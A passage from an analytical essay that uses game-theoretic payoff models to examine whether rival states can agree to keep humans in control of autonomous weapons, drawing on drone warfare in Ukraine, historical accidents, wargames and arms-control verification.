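| Both changes | 1 | 0 | −5 | −4 | Chicken |

When l is 4, a state loses less by restraining alone than by joining its rival in delegation, so it no longer needs to trust its rival. Jervis similarly argues that states that can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let an aggressor show its intentions before responding, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not.

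Stronger attack has the opposite effect, since a state is again tempted to delegate alone when g is 5. The case in the last row could arise if interceptors protected a restrained state fairly well but a state that delegated alone still gained from using swarms.

A defensive advantage helps only if a state that restrains can use it. If the best defences are autonomous and a pact bans them, l stays high. Strong autonomous defences could even make a pact harder to reach, because they make mutual delegation less dangerous. If the extra loss x falls from 1 to 0, P rises to −4, and the probability a state must assign to its rival's restraint before restraining itself rises from one-half to two-thirds.

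### Where autonomous weapons fit

Autonomous interceptors around a fixed site come closest to the doubly stable case. Jervis considers a weapon purely defensive if, like a fort, it can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's territory. Mobile interceptors are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft weapons must wait for the enemy to come to them, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield. Interceptor drones also resemble attack drones. FPRI's *Better Late Than Never* (2026) describes one model, which carries an explosive warhead, as both a loitering munition and an interceptor.

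Loitering munitions are usually classed as offensive. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* says they are designed primarily for offence, particularly those that hunt air-defence radars. But a defender can also use drones against an invading army or fleet. Cogan and Panda's *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* argues that drones could help Taiwan by increasing an attacker's losses and disrupting its supplies, provided that Taiwan can buy them at reasonable cost, keep producing them and adapt its doctrine. Loitering munitions therefore belong in the top row, and their column depends on the terrain and on who has to advance.

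Jervis counts weapons that rely on surprise as almost always offensive, so swarms seem to be the doubly dangerous case if they rely on it. This classification is also disputable, because a swarm could guard a ship as well as attack one. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, criticises most writing on emerging technologies for assuming, without testing, that they favour attack.

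### How numbers change the balance

A weapon can favour attack in small numbers and defence in large ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, illustrate this with a wall. A wall along half a border is easy to go around, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as useful.

When forces on both sides are small, an attacker can concentrate on places the defender has left thinly covered. As both forces grow, more attackers get through these gaps. Eventually the defender can cover every approach, and attacks begin to fail. Garfinkel and Dafoe find this pattern in models of ground invasions and of the search for software flaws.

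To apply their invasion model to drones, suppose a ship can be approached from ten directions, and each side can fit at most 100 drones in each direction before they get in each other's way. One defending drone can stop two attacking drones. The defender does not know where the attack will come from, so it spreads its drones evenly, while the attacker fills as many directions as it can. If A drones attack in one direction and D defend it, A − 2D get through, or none if this is negative.

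| Drones on each side | Directions attacked | Defenders in each direction | Attackers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 80 |
| 200 | 2 | 20 | 120 |
| 300 | 3 | 30 | 120 |
| 400 | 4 | 40 | 80 |
| 500 | 5 | 50 | 0 |

The share of attackers that get through falls with each row, from 80% to zero, but the number that get through rises before it falls. A higher interception rate can therefore coincide with more damage.

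Limits on numbers can also backfire. Cutting both swarms from 500 to 200 would raise the number that get through from 0 to 120, but cutting them from 200 to 100 would lower it from 120 to 80. If states need autonomy to operate very large swarms, a ban on delegation could raise or lower the number that get through.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "plausible but far from certain" for swarms. It requires enough defending drones to fill the airspace around a target, and guns or other weapons may matter more than defending swarms. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is less likely to reach this point, because interceptors miss and too many of them would interfere with one another. If each missile faces one interceptor with an 80% chance of success, an average of 20 out of 100 missiles get through, and 200 out of 1,000. Growth on both sides then keeps favouring the attacker.

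A companion essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), warns that forecasts of the balance have often failed. It suggests that the effects of larger numbers of weapons will probably be easier to predict than those of new kinds of weapon, because armies have to discover the right tactics for new kinds by trial and error.

### Which systems are automated, and how well they work

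Kallenborn doubts that autonomy itself favours offence or defence, because almost any weapon or vehicle could have it. Cheap swarms might destroy air defences and clear the way for crewed aircraft, but autonomy could also improve those defences. Self-driving supply convoys would mostly help an advancing army, although they might cope badly with an ambush. Better intelligence would help attackers find weak points and help defenders anticipate attacks.

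He expects unreliable machines to favour the defender. A vision system may recognise a tank on a sunny day and miss it in fog or behind a tree, and a defender fighting on its own ground has more ways to confuse the system. His example is the Uran-9, an uncrewed Russian combat vehicle that performed poorly in Syria. It struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving. It also had faults in its suspension and remote control, so its poor performance is only partly evidence about autonomy.

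Kallenborn also expects defensive machines to be cheaper, since they may not need to move and can be built for a known battlefield. But he thinks sparing soldiers' lives could make wars easier to start, which he counts as a benefit to offence. Sparing lives could make a government more willing to attack, but would not make the attack more likely to succeed.

### Evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers the most evidence on mass drone attacks. According to CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025), Russian launches of one-way attack drones rose from 1,900 to 5,300 a month, and close to 20% hit their targets. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* puts the hit rate earlier in the war below 10%. At those rates, monthly hits would have risen from fewer than 190 to about 1,060.

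This increase does not cleanly test Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which both sides grow together and use the same weapons throughout. Russia had also begun flying improved drones at higher altitudes, where they passed through gaps in radar coverage.

More recent interception rates vary widely by weapon. The drone figures in the next table come from Ukraine's General Staff, as reported in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*, and Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). The ballistic missile figure is from CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026).

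| Russian weapon | Period in 2026 | Share stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Shahed drones | October | 89% | UA.News |
| Jet-powered Shahed drones | October | 66% | UA.News |
| Conventional Shaheds and decoys | 22–28 November | 91% | UNN |
| Jet-powered Shahed drones | 22–28 November | 77.4% | UNN |
| Lancet and Molniya loitering munitions | 29 October–4 November | about 91% | Libertad Digital |
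| Ballistic missiles | 2026 | 10.2% | CSIS |

Ukraine has an interest in reporting high interception rates, and decoys can inflate them. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 launches that month, of which only 3,065 were strike drones. If Ukraine had stopped 80% of the total, including every decoy, it would have stopped only about two-thirds of the strike drones.

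Cheap interceptors have lowered the defender's costs. An adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry put their average price at up to $3,000, according to NV's *P1-Sun interceptors shot down over 3,000 Shahed drones in 2026* (2026). President Zelenskyy put their average success rate at 68%, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine's Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills*. At those figures, destroying a drone would cost about $4,400, while CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates that each Shahed costs $35,000.

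An interceptor missile can cost several hundred thousand dollars, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. Even a $3,000 interceptor drone costs more than a basic Molniya attack drone, which sold for about $1,500 in May 2026. These comparisons leave out the cost of radar and crews, and the value of what an attack would have destroyed.

Much of this defence does not depend on full delegation. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor uses image recognition to guide its final approach, and a human can still choose the target. DroneXL's *Ukraine Is Scaling Up Interceptor Drones* (2026) reports that the Sting has overtaken more expensive semi-autonomous competitors. Greater autonomy also would not make interceptors fast enough to catch every drone. UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that Ukrainian crews told the BBC some Shaheds had become too fast for their interceptors.

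The war also shows why the balance between offence and defence may differ from one military aim to another. By November 2026 the front line had barely moved for months, which suggests that defence had the advantage in Jervis's sense. Yet industry sources told Reuters that Ukrainian drones had cut Russia's oil refining capacity by about 30%, according to BOL News' *Ukraine's biggest drone attack sends shockwaves across 16 Russian regions*. CSIS's *Operational Fires in the Age of Punishment* used daily Russian casualties as a proxy for the intensity of ground fighting and found no statistically significant link between that intensity and Russian strikes.

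Ukraine has succeeded against refineries partly because Russia is too large to defend everywhere. Ukrainian drones have reached Omsk, about 2,500 km from the border. Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, says in Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026) that, as a rule of thumb, about 10% of drones get through, so launching more means more hits. The results could be very different for a small state with a few well-defended sites. The Ukrainian evidence shows that cheap defence against slow drones is possible, but not how two fully autonomous forces would fare against each other.

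### Would an exemption for defence help?

A pact that let states keep autonomous defences against incoming munitions would lower l, but it could also raise g if a state used those defences to attack or to cover an advance. In the stag hunt above, such an exemption would make restraint dominant if it lowered l from 6 to 4 and raised g by less than 1. If it raised g by more than 1, the game would become chicken.

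Diplomats between the world wars also struggled to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. In 1933 President Roosevelt proposed abolishing the weapons that make a successful attack possible. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga objected that whether a weapon looked offensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some weapons were clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even if nobody could draw an exact line between the two. Most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful for attack.

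Simon's approach suggests limiting the exemption to fixed, short-range guns that fire only at incoming missiles, shells or drones. An interwar military committee similarly treated weapons as defensive if they could not move under their own power or could do so only after a long delay.

Interceptor drones are harder to exempt from a pact. Just Security reports that Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 a day by early 2026. If a state could adapt such drones to strike vehicles or troops, a general exemption would let it openly build a large offensive force. A pact could instead allow the drones but require a human to choose each target, although inspectors would then have to determine how the software worked.

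The exemption would also have to depend on what the defences protect. During the Cold War, some supporters of arms control opposed missile defences around cities but favoured them around missile fields. Protecting missiles preserved a state's ability to retaliate, whereas protecting cities could have made it less afraid of retaliation and more willing to attack.

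## Do accidents give rivals a reason to keep humans in control?

Automated defences sometimes shoot down the wrong aircraft, and weapons that roam more widely could make worse mistakes. Fear of such accidents might persuade a state to keep humans in control out of self-interest, but this depends on when the accidents happen. Some can happen as soon as one state delegates, whatever its rival does, and these count towards a in the payoff model. Others happen only when two automated forces meet, and these count towards x.

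### Why it matters when the harm occurs

Suppose that a state's autonomous weapons have a 5% chance of starting a war by mistake, and that such a war would lower each side's payoff by 60. Delegation then lowers a state's expected payoff by an extra 3, which raises a from 2 to 5. If its rival delegates, the rival's errors also lower the state's expected payoff by 3, whether or not the state delegates too. This reduces P and S equally, so it does not affect the state's choice.

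If the same 5% chance arises only when both sides' weapons meet, x rises from 1 to 4 and a stays at 2.

| When a mistaken war can start | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added danger | 2 | 0 | −2 | −6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Whenever a state delegates | −1 | 0 | −8 | −9 | Stag hunt |
| Only when both delegate | 2 | 0 | −5 | −6 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the second row, a state that trusts its rival to restrain does best to restrain too. In the third row, such a state would still delegate, because a state that delegates alone never faces the danger. The clash between swarms that Altmann and Sauer describe belongs in the third row, because they say it would not occur against a rival without autonomous weapons.

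### When shared danger produces chicken

If x is large enough, the game becomes chicken. With x = 6 and the other starting numbers unchanged, T is 2, R is 0, S is −6 and P is −7. The game then has three equilibria. In two of them, one state delegates and the other keeps humans in control. In the third, each state delegates with a fixed probability that makes its rival indifferent between the two moves.

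Let p be the probability that the rival delegates. The average payoff is −6p from restraint and 2(1 − p) − 7p, or 2 − 9p, from delegation. These are equal when p is 2/3. If each state delegates with that probability, both delegate with probability 4/9, or about 44%, and both restrain with probability only 1/9. The probability p can also represent one government's uncertainty about what the other will do, so the model does not require governments to choose at random.

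The next table changes only x and uses this third equilibrium wherever the game is chicken.

| x | Game | Chance that each delegates | Chance that both delegate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | −2 |
| 4 | Prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | −5 |
| 6 | Chicken | 67% | 44% | −4 |
| 8 | Chicken | 40% | 16% | −2.4 |
| 23 | Chicken | 10% | 1% | −0.6 |

A moderate danger is worst for both states, because it does great harm without deterring either. Even at x = 23, where mutual delegation would give each side a payoff of −24, there is a 1% chance that both delegate.

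A government may also try to commit itself first, for example by sending out autonomous weapons that it cannot recall. If both governments try this at once, neither gives way.

### Accidents that need no automated enemy

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz blames false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. The losses did not depend on Iraq having autonomous weapons, so they count towards a. Altmann and Sauer warn that more autonomous weapons could attack their own side faster than anyone could intervene. This risk gives armed forces a reason to keep a human in the decision.

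But a human is useful only if willing to overrule the machine. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a system with or without a highly reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a similar argument in April 2026. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exception for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough time to stop an obvious mistake, but it is hardly enough to check whose aircraft is being targeted.

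Because people also make mistakes, only the accidents that delegation adds count towards a. Horowitz points out that tired, angry or poorly trained soldiers cause deaths too, and that software might do better. Any improvement would count towards m. Two Patriot losses are therefore weak evidence of the size of a without a comparison with what human gunners would have done.

Older accidents may also be a poor guide to newer weapons. According to the advocacy group's paper, systems such as Patriot follow rules that engineers wrote, so the engineers can trace an error afterwards. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from examples and can fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions. A model trained on overhead images of Houston, for example, would not perform well on images of Germany or Russia. An army might therefore underestimate the risk of failure until it fights somewhere new.

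An error can also hit a rival or its civilians. On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Forge, an Australian military education site, attributes the mistake to the ship's automated Aegis system, which it says identified the airliner as an attacking fighter. It also says the crew fired despite conflicting data, so the system was not solely at fault. The United States called the shooting an accident, but Iran's leaders called it deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America.

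Iran misread what had happened even though its own force was not automated. This kind of error can therefore harm a state even when it is the only one that delegates, whereas a clash between two swarms requires both sides to delegate. But the *Vincennes* case is weak evidence that such errors lead to war, because Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq later that month.

Burgess Laird describes another danger for a state that delegates to machines when its rival does not, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). He thinks Russia is unlikely to match American autonomous weapons and will rely more on nuclear and hypersonic ones. In his scenario, set in about 2030, Russia has invaded part of the Baltics and NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. Russia's nuclear forces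 depend on some of the same networks as these targets, so Russia might think NATO was trying to disarm it, and might use its nuclear weapons while it still could.

Nothing malfunctions in this scenario, and missiles under human control could cause the same alarm. Laird himself says Russia already sees American precision weapons as a threat to its nuclear forces. So *a* should include only the extra fear that swarms would cause, which might be small.

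Evidence from 2026 concerns software that helps people choose targets. The advocacy group's paper describes targeting errors in the campaign against Iran, in which American forces used the Maven Smart System to find targets quickly. The paper expresses doubt that human analysts had the ability and capacity to assess the system's recommendations properly. But it does not show that the software caused the errors, and people were still supposed to make the final decision. If the errors came from rushed approval, they are a warning about nominal human control as much as about delegating decisions to machines.

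### When automated forces meet

The usual evidence for x comes from financial markets. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, major American share prices collapsed, and Altmann and Sauer say high-speed computer trading played an essential part. Automatic "circuit breakers" then suspended trading and stopped the fall from spreading. In a smaller case in 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

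These cases show that programs can together produce a result none of their owners wanted, but not how often this would happen between armed forces, which meet far less often than trading programs do. Altmann and Sauer think the military version would be harder to control, because a stock exchange can halt all trading but no authority can impose a pause on rival states. The two sides also cannot rehearse an encounter between their swarms.

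RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate just as fast. In the scenario, which Wong describes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China has become the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to counterbalance it, and all sides have AI and autonomous systems.

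In the game, accidents did give rivals a reason to keep humans in control. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, and Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. The fighting went on to kill people, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". The researchers had wondered whether robots might just destroy one another without anybody caring.

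Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. One would expect this in a game of chicken, where a state gains if its rival believes the state can no longer back down. This suggests that governments might choose autonomy in a crisis because it is dangerous.

The report also concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Laird, who contributed to it, gives the example of a state that reduces its attacks to make room for talks. Weapons programmed to use every tactical opening might treat the pause as a chance to attack.

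RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends further games. Every side had autonomous systems, so the game cannot separate a from x. Players with ordinary weapons might have escalated just as far, but the game had no such group for comparison. A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks calls for wargames that work more like experiments, with controlled conditions and enough repetitions to test a hypothesis, so that the field can "move beyond anecdote". By that standard, RAND's game is useful for identifying what could happen, but it cannot show how likely those outcomes are.

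The Forge reports that Erik Lin-Greenberg used wargames and surveys to show that officers retaliate less aggressively when they lose a drone than when they lose a crewed aircraft. If so, a battle between two swarms might be easier to contain than Altmann and Sauer fear, at least as long as nobody is killed.

The Forge replies that leaders may take greater risks if they expect a mild response. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump ordered a strike in return, cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and opted for cyber-attacks. In 2018 an Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria, and Israel shot it down and bombed the base it came from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and other military positions near Damascus.

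The 2019 crisis fits Lin-Greenberg's finding, since the response was milder than a strike that would have killed people. In 2018 the fighting escalated after Israel lost a crewed jet. Together with RAND's game, these cases suggest that x depends less on how many machines two swarms would destroy than on how soon people would start to die. The cases are only a guide, because people controlled the drones.

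### Cutting tests to get ahead

Competition can make weapons less safe even if nobody wants them to be. In models of a safety race, each competitor can field a weapon sooner by testing it less, but then has more accidents. A simple version shows how this works. Suppose that both states have decided to delegate, and let c be the share of its testing that a state skips and c′ the share that its rival skips. Fielding first is worth 3, and a state's chance of being first is one-half plus half the difference between c and c′. Skipping tests costs it 3c² in extra accidents, so its average payoff is

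3 × (1/2 + (c − c′)/2) − 3c².

As a state skips more tests, its expected gain from fielding its weapon first rises at a constant rate of 1.5, and its loss from accidents rises at a rate of 6c, where c is the share of tests it skips. The two rates are equal when c is 0.25, so each state skips a quarter of its tests, whatever its rival does. Neither becomes more likely to be first, and each loses about 0.19 to extra accidents. Both would be better off if both tested fully, so this is a prisoner's dilemma inside the larger game.

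If fielding first is worth 6, each state skips half its tests and loses 0.75. The same happens if fielding first is still worth 3 but half the harm from each state's accidents falls on its rival, because each state then ignores the harm to its rival when it decides how much to test.

A state that delegates alone has nobody to race and can finish its tests, so accidents caused by a safety race belong in x. But if a state skips tests merely because it fears that its rival is racing, it will have the extra accidents even if it turns out to be alone. Those accidents then count towards a, although the state may not notice this until it has fielded the weapon.

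According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called for adopting AI at "wartime speed". The group argues that American officials now see delay as worse than going ahead before settling questions of safety and oversight. Hegseth's call covers AI in general, and a faster programme need not skip tests if it also pays for more testers.

In the model, both states keep three-quarters of their testing because they suffer from their own accidents. Experts in a wargame run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution went further, according to Breaking Defense (2024). They thought safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels were a dominant strategy, which the United States and its allies should adopt even if China refused to do so, or agreed and then broke the rules.

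However, safer weapons are more tempting to use. If better rules cut the harm from accidents, a, from 5 to 2, the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. A government that already intends to delegate should still adopt the rules, but it should not expect them to make its rival more willing to hold back.

### Do armed forces already avoid unreliable weapons?

Horowitz thinks that many warnings about AI accidents underestimate military caution, because "militaries want their systems to work" and a weapon with serious safety flaws does not work well. Modern armed forces test their weapons strictly, and AI is hard to test fully, which he says is a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. The Belfer Center similarly expects senior American officials to limit fully autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because nobody can see clearly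 how advanced AI models reach their decisions.

This argument is strongest for accidents that hurt the armed forces themselves. A general whose drones attack his own troops has a strong reason to withdraw them, but he may care less about harm to foreign civilians. He also cannot learn much about x from testing, since he does not have the enemy's software to test against. Military caution is therefore more likely to prevent another Patriot case than a clash between two swarms.

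Caution also depends on what officers believe about the technology. Horowitz expects the greatest danger when enthusiasm leads militaries to deploy an algorithm before researchers have fixed serious safety problems. The danger is smaller if progress is very fast, because the weapons may become reliable before they can do much harm, or very slow, because armed forces will probably see that the weapons are not ready. Early accidents could turn a military bureaucracy against the whole technology, which would bring restraint for a while without any pact.

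Such restraint may not last. If armed forces field only weapons that pass strict tests, those weapons will have a low accident cost, and the forces will be strongly tempted to delegate to them. As engineers reduce the accident cost a from 7 to 5, restraint stops being dominant and the game becomes a stag hunt. When a falls to 2, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of accidents thus gives states a reason to negotiate early, while a pact needs only trust, but the pact should include penalties that will still deter cheating once the weapons work well.

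### An agreement on incidents

Some accidents will happen whatever states decide, and Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" to stop them from escalating. He bases it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union notified each other and shared information to prevent misunderstandings between their navies. He thinks that agreement mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. The new one would encourage states to share information about autonomous systems in the field and to tell each other when something goes wrong.

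Horowitz thinks the agreement would work best in peacetime. A government may find it hard to prove that a software error was an accident, and the agreement could also reveal what a weapon can do or help a rival make its own weapons more reliable. He suggests starting with technology that improves safety without adding capability, like the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. He admits it is unclear how this could work for AI.

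If the agreement succeeds, mutual delegation becomes less dangerous, so the threat of it deters less. Suppose the agreement reduces x from 1 to 0 in the starting prisoner's dilemma. P rises from −2 to −1, so two states that would delegate anyway are each better off by 1. But in a repeated game, restraint now holds only if each state gives the next round a weight δ of at least 0.67, up from 0.5. Two states with a δ of 0.6 could therefore sustain mutual restraint before the agreement but not after it.

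In chicken, an agreement that only partly succeeds can leave both states worse off. With x = 6, each gets −4 on average if both choose at random. If the agreement cuts x to 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which both delegate for certain and get −5. They would do better than without the agreement only if it cut x below 3.

An incidents agreement could also protect a pact of restraint by letting a government explain a strike that its rival had mistaken for an autonomous attack. Halving the chance of such mistakes would double the expected life of a pact that relies on the threat of permanent retaliation.

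States could keep this benefit and avoid most of the drawback if their agreement covered all uncrewed weapons, including those with a human operator. If the agreement made all four outcomes safer by the same amount, it would not change the temptation to delegate or the threat of retaliation. The two governments could also start to calm a crisis without first arguing about whether a person or a machine had chosen the target.

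## Can restraint last when autonomy is a software setting?

A pact of restraint depends on knowing whether a person or a machine chose a target, though two governments can calm a crisis without settling that question. The repeated game described earlier assumes that a state sees within one round that its rival has delegated targeting to machines, and responds in the next. With autonomous weapons, the state may find out much later or never.

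### Why outsiders cannot see the difference

Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy may amount to little more than a checkbox on an operator's screen. When the box is ticked, a drone attacks on its own instead of waiting for approval, using the same camera and warhead. Sauer (2021) concludes in *Stepping back from the brink* that nobody can tell from the outside how far a weapon depends on human input.

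Older treaties relied on counting. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for counting nuclear weapons, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe counted military hardware. Counting drones can't show whether a force is limiting their autonomy, because a force that lets its drones act autonomously can own the same number of the same drones as one that doesn't.

The human decision may be made outside the weapon. Sauer describes a simulated attack on a warship that General David Goldfein, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, presented in Dubai in 2019. A satellite spotted the ship and passed the data to other surveillance and command systems, which assigned a destroyer to fire a missile. The only human decision was made aboard the destroyer. Removing that decision would make the whole chain autonomous, but an inspector who took the missile apart would find no change.

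Inspectors could ask to read the software instead. Altmann and Sauer doubt that any state would let them, and add that the state could change the software back within minutes of the inspection. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) raise the same objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, noting that a state can update many weapons quickly, and far more easily than it can build extra missiles or nuclear enrichment plants.

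### Use, capability and the time to switch

A pact has to deal with forbidden use, forbidden capability and the short time between them.

The forbidden use is an attack in which a machine chose the target, but the wreckage and witness accounts may be the same as if a person had chosen it. The 1925 ban on using poison gas had no inspectors either, Scharre and Lamberth note, but soldiers know when they have been gassed, whereas the victims of a drone may not know whether it had an operator. Analysts still disagree about whether the Kargu-2 drones in Libya chose their own targets.

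Forbidden capability means having software that could choose targets, even if unused. If nobody has used it, there is no attack to investigate. Much of the code may also be legal, since human-controlled drones use tracking and steering software too.

A state's breakout time is the time it needs to move from compliance to a usable forbidden weapon. If the software already exists, this may be a few minutes, so even an accurate inspection gives little assurance that the state will still be compliant the next day.

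A pact could ban only the use of autonomous weapons, or it could ban the capability too. History gives some support to the broader ban. Between the world wars, states tried to regulate how navies used submarines and how air forces bombed cities. When war came, they held back at first, but the rules proved too hard to follow in combat. Scharre and Lamberth think banning the weapons outright might have worked better. But submarines and bombers are easy to recognise, and a ban on capability is much less useful if nobody can see the capability.

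### When detection comes late

Suppose that a state cheats for k rounds before its rival responds with permanent retaliation. The cheat gets T in each of those rounds and P afterwards. Restraint is at least as good when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the starting numbers, the right-hand side is 0.5.

| Rounds of cheating before retaliation (k) | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
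| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Slow retaliation makes a pact much more sensitive to the risk of war. With patience at 0.95 and retaliation taking four rounds, restraint fails once the chance of a decisive war exceeds about 11% per round. The threshold is 47% if retaliation takes one round.

Slow detection also undoes the benefit of dividing a pact into small stages. If the rival needs all ten stages in the earlier example to notice a violation, the weight on its response falls back to 0.475 and restraint fails.

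### When detection is uncertain

A rival may also miss a violation altogether. Let q now stand for the probability that it catches cheating in any given round. A state that cheats once gains T − R. If its rival catches it, the state loses R − P in every later round, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating does not pay when

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

When δ is 0.9, q needs to be only 0.11. A rival that misses eight out of nine violations can therefore still deter them, because the one it catches ends the pact for good. The required q rises to 0.17 when δ falls to 0.855, and to 1 when δ falls to 0.5.

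Unpredictable detection deters cheating better than detection after a fixed delay. At a δ of 0.9, a state would cheat if it knew it had seven safe rounds. If its rival instead has an 11% chance of catching it in each round, detection takes nine rounds on average, but cheating is no longer worthwhile because the rival might catch it in the first round. Surprise checks are therefore more useful than inspections on a published schedule.

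These results assume permanent retaliation and no false alarms. If both sides return to restraint after two rounds of retaliation, q must be at least 0.58 instead of 0.11. If retaliation is permanent but honest behaviour sets it off with probability f in each round, restraint becomes less valuable because the pact may collapse anyway. With the starting numbers and a δ of 0.9, the condition becomes q ≥ 0.11 + 2f. A false-alarm rate of 2% raises the required q to 0.15, and a rate of 10% raises it to 0.31. A government that accuses its rival after every ambiguous strike will catch more cheats, but it may weaken the pact.

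The formula also assumes that a cheater gets the full gain from cheating in every round before it is detected. This overstates the gain in peacetime, when the secret software isn't being used in battle. The cheater benefits once fighting starts, which is also when future payoffs matter least to it.

Much weaker verification can be enough in a stag hunt, where a state wants to cheat only if it expects its rival to. Katzke and Futerman make this point about treaties on superintelligence. With an accident cost of 5, a state holds back if it is at least 50% sure that its rival will. Suppose it starts out 40% sure, and inspectors who would catch a delegating rival half the time find nothing. Its confidence should rise to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 57%, which is enough. This works only if the inspectors' findings still hold when the state decides.

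### When both sides can switch in minutes

A peacetime promise of restraint is weak when breakout time is close to zero. A state that plans to delegate to machines on the first day of a war gives up almost nothing by keeping humans in control until then, so its restraint is a poor signal of its intentions. Its rival could verify twenty years of perfect compliance and still not know whether the state would keep humans in control once war began.

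But the victim can switch too. Let λ again be the share of the contest during which one state delegates alone before its rival follows. The first to switch still averages 4λ − 2. The victim gets S until it switches and P afterward, an average of −2 − 4λ. Mutual restraint still brings 0 and mutual delegation −2.

| Share of the contest before the victim follows (λ) | Payoff to the first to switch | Payoff to the victim | Game | Trust needed for restraint |
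|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.8 | −2.2 | Stag hunt | 10% |
| 0.25 | −1 | −3 | Stag hunt | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust is not enough |
| 1 | 2 | −6 | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust is not enough |

A fast response can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the victim needs only 5% of the contest to catch up, switching first gains a state so little that it should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 10% chance that its rival will.

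The victim's delay includes the time it takes to notice the violation and decide what to do, as well as the time to change the software. Fast switching therefore supports restraint only if detection is also fast. In a war lasting 100 days, a state that recognises autonomous attacks within five days is in the first row. A state that argues about the evidence for 75 days is in the third row, however quickly it could change the software.

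The victim must also have working software to switch to. A pact that bans the capability could leave an honest state without any, while a dishonest one keeps a copy. A pact that bans only use would let both sides keep tested software in reserve. Scharre and Lamberth say that fear of enemy reprisal restrains armed forces in war more than international disapproval does, and a ban on use alone preserves that fear. But it also means that a false alarm could end restraint on both sides within the hour.

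This changes if the first minutes decide the war. Suppose the opening attack gives the side that switches first an additional lasting gain B, averaged over the contest. At a λ of 0.05, switching first benefits that side if B is above 1.8. A gain that large is plausible if the attack destroys something the victim needs to respond, such as the command post that would send the new software, and the victim cannot replace it before the war ends. A force under human control must also be unable to do the same damage, since otherwise the danger exists with or without autonomy.

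Two swarms a few hundred metres apart might meet all three conditions, but a long front with reserves behind it, like the one in Ukraine, probably would not. The minimum distances discussed earlier would lower B, and rivals can check those distances far more easily than they can check software.

### What inspectors give away

More intrusive inspections would raise q and shorten the delay, but what inspectors see may help their own side fight. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main obstacle to limiting arms. They think fear of secret cheating alone cannot explain the lack of agreements, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect.

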